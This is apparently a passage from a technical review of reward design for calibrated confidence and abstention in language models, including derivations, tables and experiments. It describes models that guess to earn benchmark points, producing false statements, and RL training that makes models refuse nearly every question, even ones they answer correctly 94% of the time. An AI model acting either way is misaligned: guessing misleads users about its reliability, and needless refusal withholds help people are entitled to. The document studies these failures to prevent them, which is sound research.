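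Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. A model that states a confidence of c counts as answering for every cutoff below c and as declining for every cutoff above it. If all cutoffs are equally common, the declined part adds c − c² on average. The total is therefore

Right answer: c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

Wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

Averaging over the cutoffs gives exactly the correctness reward minus the Brier score. At a confidence of 70%, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. The derivation shows why the Brier term should have a weight of 1, which Damani and colleagues' formula assumes. If very low and very high cutoffs are the most common, the same averaging gives a clipped log score with a large enough correctness reward.

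Tan and colleagues prove that this construction gives every safe reward, provided the developer may also add one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers. Choosing a safe reward therefore means choosing how much weight to give each cutoff. The weights depend on how one scales the reward for each user. If declining always earns 0, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), then weighting all cutoffs equally gives the hybrid reward, not the Brier version.

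Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, two much larger models from 2025, although it knew far fewer of the answers. This suggests that a model can learn to estimate how likely it is to be right on subjects it wasn't trained on, without learning the answers themselves.

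A developer can also keep the confidence score out of the answer's reward. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a second network called the critic learns to predict the policy's reward by minimising squared error. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the chance of being right. Wu and colleagues found this estimate to be a strong baseline. The second model in Damani and colleagues' experiment, which estimated the confidence of finished answers, played the same role. Neither approach gives the policy an incentive to answer wrongly, because the policy's reward depends only on correctness. The main drawback of a separate model is the extra compute needed to train and run it.

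### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Safe rewards differ in how much a model loses by misstating its confidence, and Tan and colleagues arrange them on a spectrum by the size of this loss. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses when it has a 70% chance of being right and misstates that chance by 20 percentage points.

| Reward | States 90% | States 50% |
|---|---|---|
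| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence reward (k = 4) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The weight G″(c) explains the pattern. It is constant for the Brier score, grows like 1/(1 − c) for the hybrid, and shrinks as c rises for the overconfidence reward, where it is proportional to 1/(c + ¼). The reward lost depends on the weight between p and the stated confidence, which is above p for an overstatement and below p for an understatement. A rule that puts more weight on high probabilities therefore penalises overstatement more heavily.

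Tan and colleagues explain this as an incentive for a model that is unsure of its own chance of success. That can't be the whole explanation, because the expected reward for a given stated confidence is a straight line in the chance of being right. A model that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 60% or 80% should therefore still say 70% under any strictly proper rule. The reward's asymmetry does matter if the model can't state exactly the number it aims for. Suppose its stated confidence lands 10 points above or below its target with equal probability. If the true chance is 70%, the best target is about 67% with the hybrid reward but still 70% with the Brier version. If training stops before the model reaches the optimum, the model could also end up on the side where errors lose less reward.

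In experiments with two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models, rewards near the overconfident end of the spectrum generally produced more overconfident models than rewards near the other end, as predicted. On BigMath, the Brier and hybrid rewards both produced well-calibrated models. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on DeepMath, which often gave answers in an invalid format. This lowered its accuracy and distorted the comparison.

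The models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident. Language models already tend to overstate their confidence before such training, and a reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence neither encourages overstatement nor provides a gradient to correct it.

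## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

A language model can also show that it is unsure by declining to answer, but most tests give no credit for this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one of two reasons why models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. The other lies in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text with cross-entropy. *Nature* published the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

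### Errors that begin in pretraining

Suppose the training text contains no false statements. Call the set of true statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. They test this classifier on a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. They prove that

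share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels true and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds directly to the left side of the inequality. If the classifier rejects a true statement, the model has given too little probability to a statement in the training distribution. When δ is small, the missing probability must be on other rejected statements. The true ones among them can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest is on false statements.

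Training with cross-entropy keeps δ small. If training adds the same amount to the logits of all the accepted statements, the average loss changes at a rate equal to the model's total probability for them minus the true total. This is the slope p − y again, applied to a group of statements, and it is zero only when the totals match. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 and its cross-entropy is very high.

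Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a birthday never appears in the training text, no classifier can do better than chance on it, and the bound implies that nearly all the birthdays the model generates for such people are wrong. The share of training facts that occur exactly once is a standard estimate of how often a newly drawn fact will be absent from the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

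The bound depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is any statement that can occur in the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version allows any division into true and false statements but assumes that the training text contains only true ones. Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes and half-truths in real text to lead to more errors.

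The bound also applies only to models that still match their training distribution, and later training can break that match. OpenAI's public summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Some errors are also easier to fix than wrong guesses about a stranger's birthday, which no model can infer from a pattern. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but a better model could learn to count letters.

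### Why guessing pays

Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model with a chance c of being right scores c on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

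Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One declines the other 30, while the other guesses and gets 3 of them right. The guesser scores 73 and the model that declines scores 70, although the guesser has made 27 false statements and the other model none. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will release the guesser. The usual correctness reward for reasoning models directly creates the same incentive to guess.

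Vempala called this argument about incentives entirely theoretical in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work. Test scores affect a model only through how developers train and select it, because they are not themselves a training loss. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced hallucinations, so post-training doesn't always encourage guessing. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests penalise abstaining.

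### The threshold for answering

The remedy they propose gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. A model with a chance c of being right then earns on average

c − λ(1 − c) = (1 + λ)c − λ

The expected score is positive when c exceeds λ/(1 + λ), a threshold named after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. A developer who wants a model to answer only when c exceeds t can set λ to t/(1 − t).

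| Penalty λ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −0.65 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

No single penalty suits every user, and the choice affects which model looks best. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rescored published results and found that a penalty below 1 was enough for a model with 16% accuracy to overtake one with 39%. Averaging the scores over all thresholds gives the confidence rewards described in the previous section.

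### How training can end in refusing everything

Chow's threshold describes the best policy under the penalty, but Che and colleagues prove that gradient training can miss that policy and drift towards refusing every question, including those the model can answer.

Let v be the logit for answering, p the corresponding probability, and v₀ the logit in the reference model. If m is the average score for answering and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the push on v is

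p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty, which should pull the model back towards v₀. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is close to zero once the model almost never answers, so the reward and the penalty then have almost no influence on the model.

The KL penalty is weak. For example, suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and λ is 4.5. Answering scores 0.45 on average on the first half and −3.4 on the second, so answering everything averages −1.475 per question. If one logit controls all the questions and β is 0.01, the reward and the KL penalty balance only after the logit has fallen by about 148. The KL penalty can't prevent this drop because the divergence stays finite as p goes to zero. For a reference model that answers 88% of questions,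 refusing all of them adds only 2.1 nats of divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.02 points.

In this example, once p is small, p falls roughly as 1/(1.475t) after t units of training, so the average reward rises towards zero as −1/t. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement while the model stopped answering.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse, and removing any one of them prevents it in the models they analyse.

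Answering everything must lose points on average, which happens when the model's average chance of being right is below Chow's threshold. On AA-Omniscience, a public test with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero at launch. If those models declined the questions they were least sure of, they would also have scored below zero by answering everything.

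The questions must share parameters that determine whether the model answers. If each question had its own logit, that logit would settle at v₀ + m/β, and the model would answer almost exactly the questions above the threshold. With a shared logit, the hard questions also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones. The model can separate them using an internal signal of how likely it is to be right, but Che and colleagues assume this signal is bounded. The signal's weight also grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the model may take a very long time to recover.

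Finally, abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training. A refusal earns 0 whether or not the model knew the answer, so it gives no information about which questions the model should attempt.

If a developer reversed the KL divergence, averaging the log ratio over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's, the penalty would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, and the answer rate would level off at a value roughly proportional to β.

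### How normalisation changes the penalty

Group-based reinforcement learning samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

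Suppose the model refuses in seven out of eight attempts and answers once. If the answer earns r, the group's average is r/8 and its standard deviation is |r|√7/8. The answer's advantage is therefore √7, or about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the average push towards answering is proportional to

chance of being right − chance of being wrong

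The push toward answering changes sign at a 50% chance of success, so training encourages answers to questions with a 70% chance, even though the penalty of 4.5 was designed to discourage them. Che and colleagues checked the calculation by listing every possible group outcome for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9, and the pushes agreed to three decimal places.

The threshold moves in this way only when the model answers much less often than once per group. When it answers more often, groups contain several answers, and normalisation changes the speed of learning but not the threshold. For questions between 50% and 82%, training therefore raises the answer rate when it is very low and lowers it when it is higher. The rate settles at a level that depends on group size, not on the penalty.

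He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, find that the size of the penalty also has no effect on the advantages in any group with only two different rewards. If half of a group answers wrongly and half refuses, the advantages are −1 and 1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals. In their training runs, such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

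Some training systems discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and draw new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected push from the reward for each response drawn, so it can't prevent the collapse. Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the designed threshold but doesn't prevent the collapse either.

### Simulations and language-model experiments

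Che and colleagues first simulated the example in which the model has a 90% chance of answering some questions correctly and a 20% chance on others, giving it a noisy signal of which kind it faced. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the trained model refused every question after 10,000 units of training, even when the signal was strong enough for an ideal policy to answer 47% of them. With a penalty of 1, answering every question gave a positive average score, and the model did not collapse into refusing everything.

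The refusals are not always permanent. In one longer simulation, the average reward became positive after about 11,500 units of training, and the model began to answer at deployment after about 33,000. With a weaker or stronger signal, the model was still refusing everything after 10 million units.

They then trained Qwen2.5 language models on a mixture of easy and difficult short factual questions, on which answering everything would lose points. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. They subtracted a group average from the rewards but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused a collapse.

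On 500 easy questions that were not in the training data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to at most 0.8% within ten training steps, and to at most 0.002% by step 8,000, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

A control run removed the reward signal from the difficult questions and kept the KL penalty. The median stayed at 100%, which shows that losses on the difficult questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the collapsed model's reward gradient was exactly zero and its KL gradient was below 0.0000000002. The control's reward gradient had a magnitude of 108.

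The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could get right when it had the option to refuse. Its probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, when the median returned to 100%, though the mean reached only 65%. This was a single run, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no recovery in 8,000 steps.

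These experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs. The researchers built the question mixtures so that answering everything would be a poor strategy, tested one family of models, and required the model to decide at a fixed position whether to refuse. They have not tested refusals in free-form text. Their theorems also don't cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, although the experiments used such models.

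Earlier projects, including TruthRL, reduced hallucinations by training with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, without causing widespread refusal. Che and colleagues note that normalisation can't distort a penalty that is already 1, and that the training data in those projects may have made it worthwhile to answer every question.

### Reporting confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues address this by removing refusals from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold only at deployment. The reward is α for a right answer plus a Brier score for the confidence. The Brier score's gradient is proportional to the error in that confidence, so it doesn't vanish the way the gradient for answering does.

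They require α to be greater than 1. At 1, the weight that Damani and colleagues used, a model with no chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0% has no incentive to improve. A proper score does not guarantee that incentive either. When Che and colleagues made the Brier score constant for all confidences below the threshold, it was still proper, but its gradient there was zero. In one simulation with a threshold of 75%, the learned confidence settled at 74.99%.

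The table shows the share of questions answered in the main simulations, with a penalty of 4.5.

| Quality of the model's signal | Ideal policy | Trained to refuse | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

With α = 2, training raised the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter language model answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy, in a single run. For both models, the researchers used a small linear model to read confidence from the language model's internal state. They didn't test whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words, as a chatbot would.

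### Training on a stated target

The other remedy keeps refusals but states the required accuracy t in each prompt and sets the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). This approach failed for Wu and colleagues, whose model declined too many questions even when the required accuracy was 0%. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's normalisation, which removed most of the information about the target from the rewards. Removing the division by the standard deviation makes the penalty's size matter again, but the penalty is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at 99%, so questions with high targets can dominate the gradient. Their method, RLEC, therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 90%, this rise reduces the reward for a right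 answer from 1 to 0.1 and the penalty from 9 to 0.9. Chow's threshold stays the same, because scaling every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which on average was still below the 90% target. When they restored the normalisation, the model declined about equally often whatever the target.

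One possible reason this model did not collapse into refusal is that answering every question earned a positive reward on average. With the targets that He and colleagues sampled, this requires accuracy above 58% at the start of training, when b is 0, and above 41% at the end, when b is 1. The trained model answered 68% of the HotpotQA test questions correctly when it had to answer. It could also easily tell from the target in the prompt when answering was risky. He and colleagues did not test a mixture as difficult as the one Che and colleagues built.

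### How the two remedies compare

Nobody has tested Che and colleagues' method against RLEC, but He and colleagues compared RLEC with Damani and colleagues' reward, which is correctness minus the Brier score. They withheld the model's answer whenever its stated confidence was below a target accuracy, t. In the table, the shortfall is the average number of percentage points by which accuracy fell below the target, counting 0 when the model met it. The utility is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. The results pool all the questions from the eight benchmarks.

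| Model size | Training | Accuracy when forced to answer | Shortfall | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Correctness only | 58.2% | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| 4 billion | Confidence report | 57.4% | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion | Stated target (RLEC) | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion | Correctness only | 64.0% | 4.5 | 0.195 |
| 30 billion | Confidence report | 64.2% | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion | Stated target (RLEC) | 64.1% | 0.1 | 0.261 |

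Utility is a fair basis for comparison because it equals RLEC's reward when b is 1, and its average over all targets is half the reward for reporting confidence. At 4 billion parameters, RLEC met its targets more closely than the confidence report but had lower utility. At 30 billion, RLEC did better on both measures, mainly because it declined to answer more often on tests of factual recall. The confidence report had higher utility on the two science benchmarks.

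Pooling hides a serious failure on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. The accuracy of the larger RLEC model's answers there was on average 37 points below the target, and the confidence-report model did equally badly.

He and colleagues found that RLEC and the confidence-report model had about equal error rates at the same share of questions answered, so RLEC was no better at detecting its own mistakes. RLEC did allow finer control, because it responded to one-percentage-point changes in the target on a difficult mathematics test, whereas the confidence-report model stated confidence only in multiples of 10%. However, one answer with a reported confidence serves users with different thresholds, while RLEC has to run again for each target.
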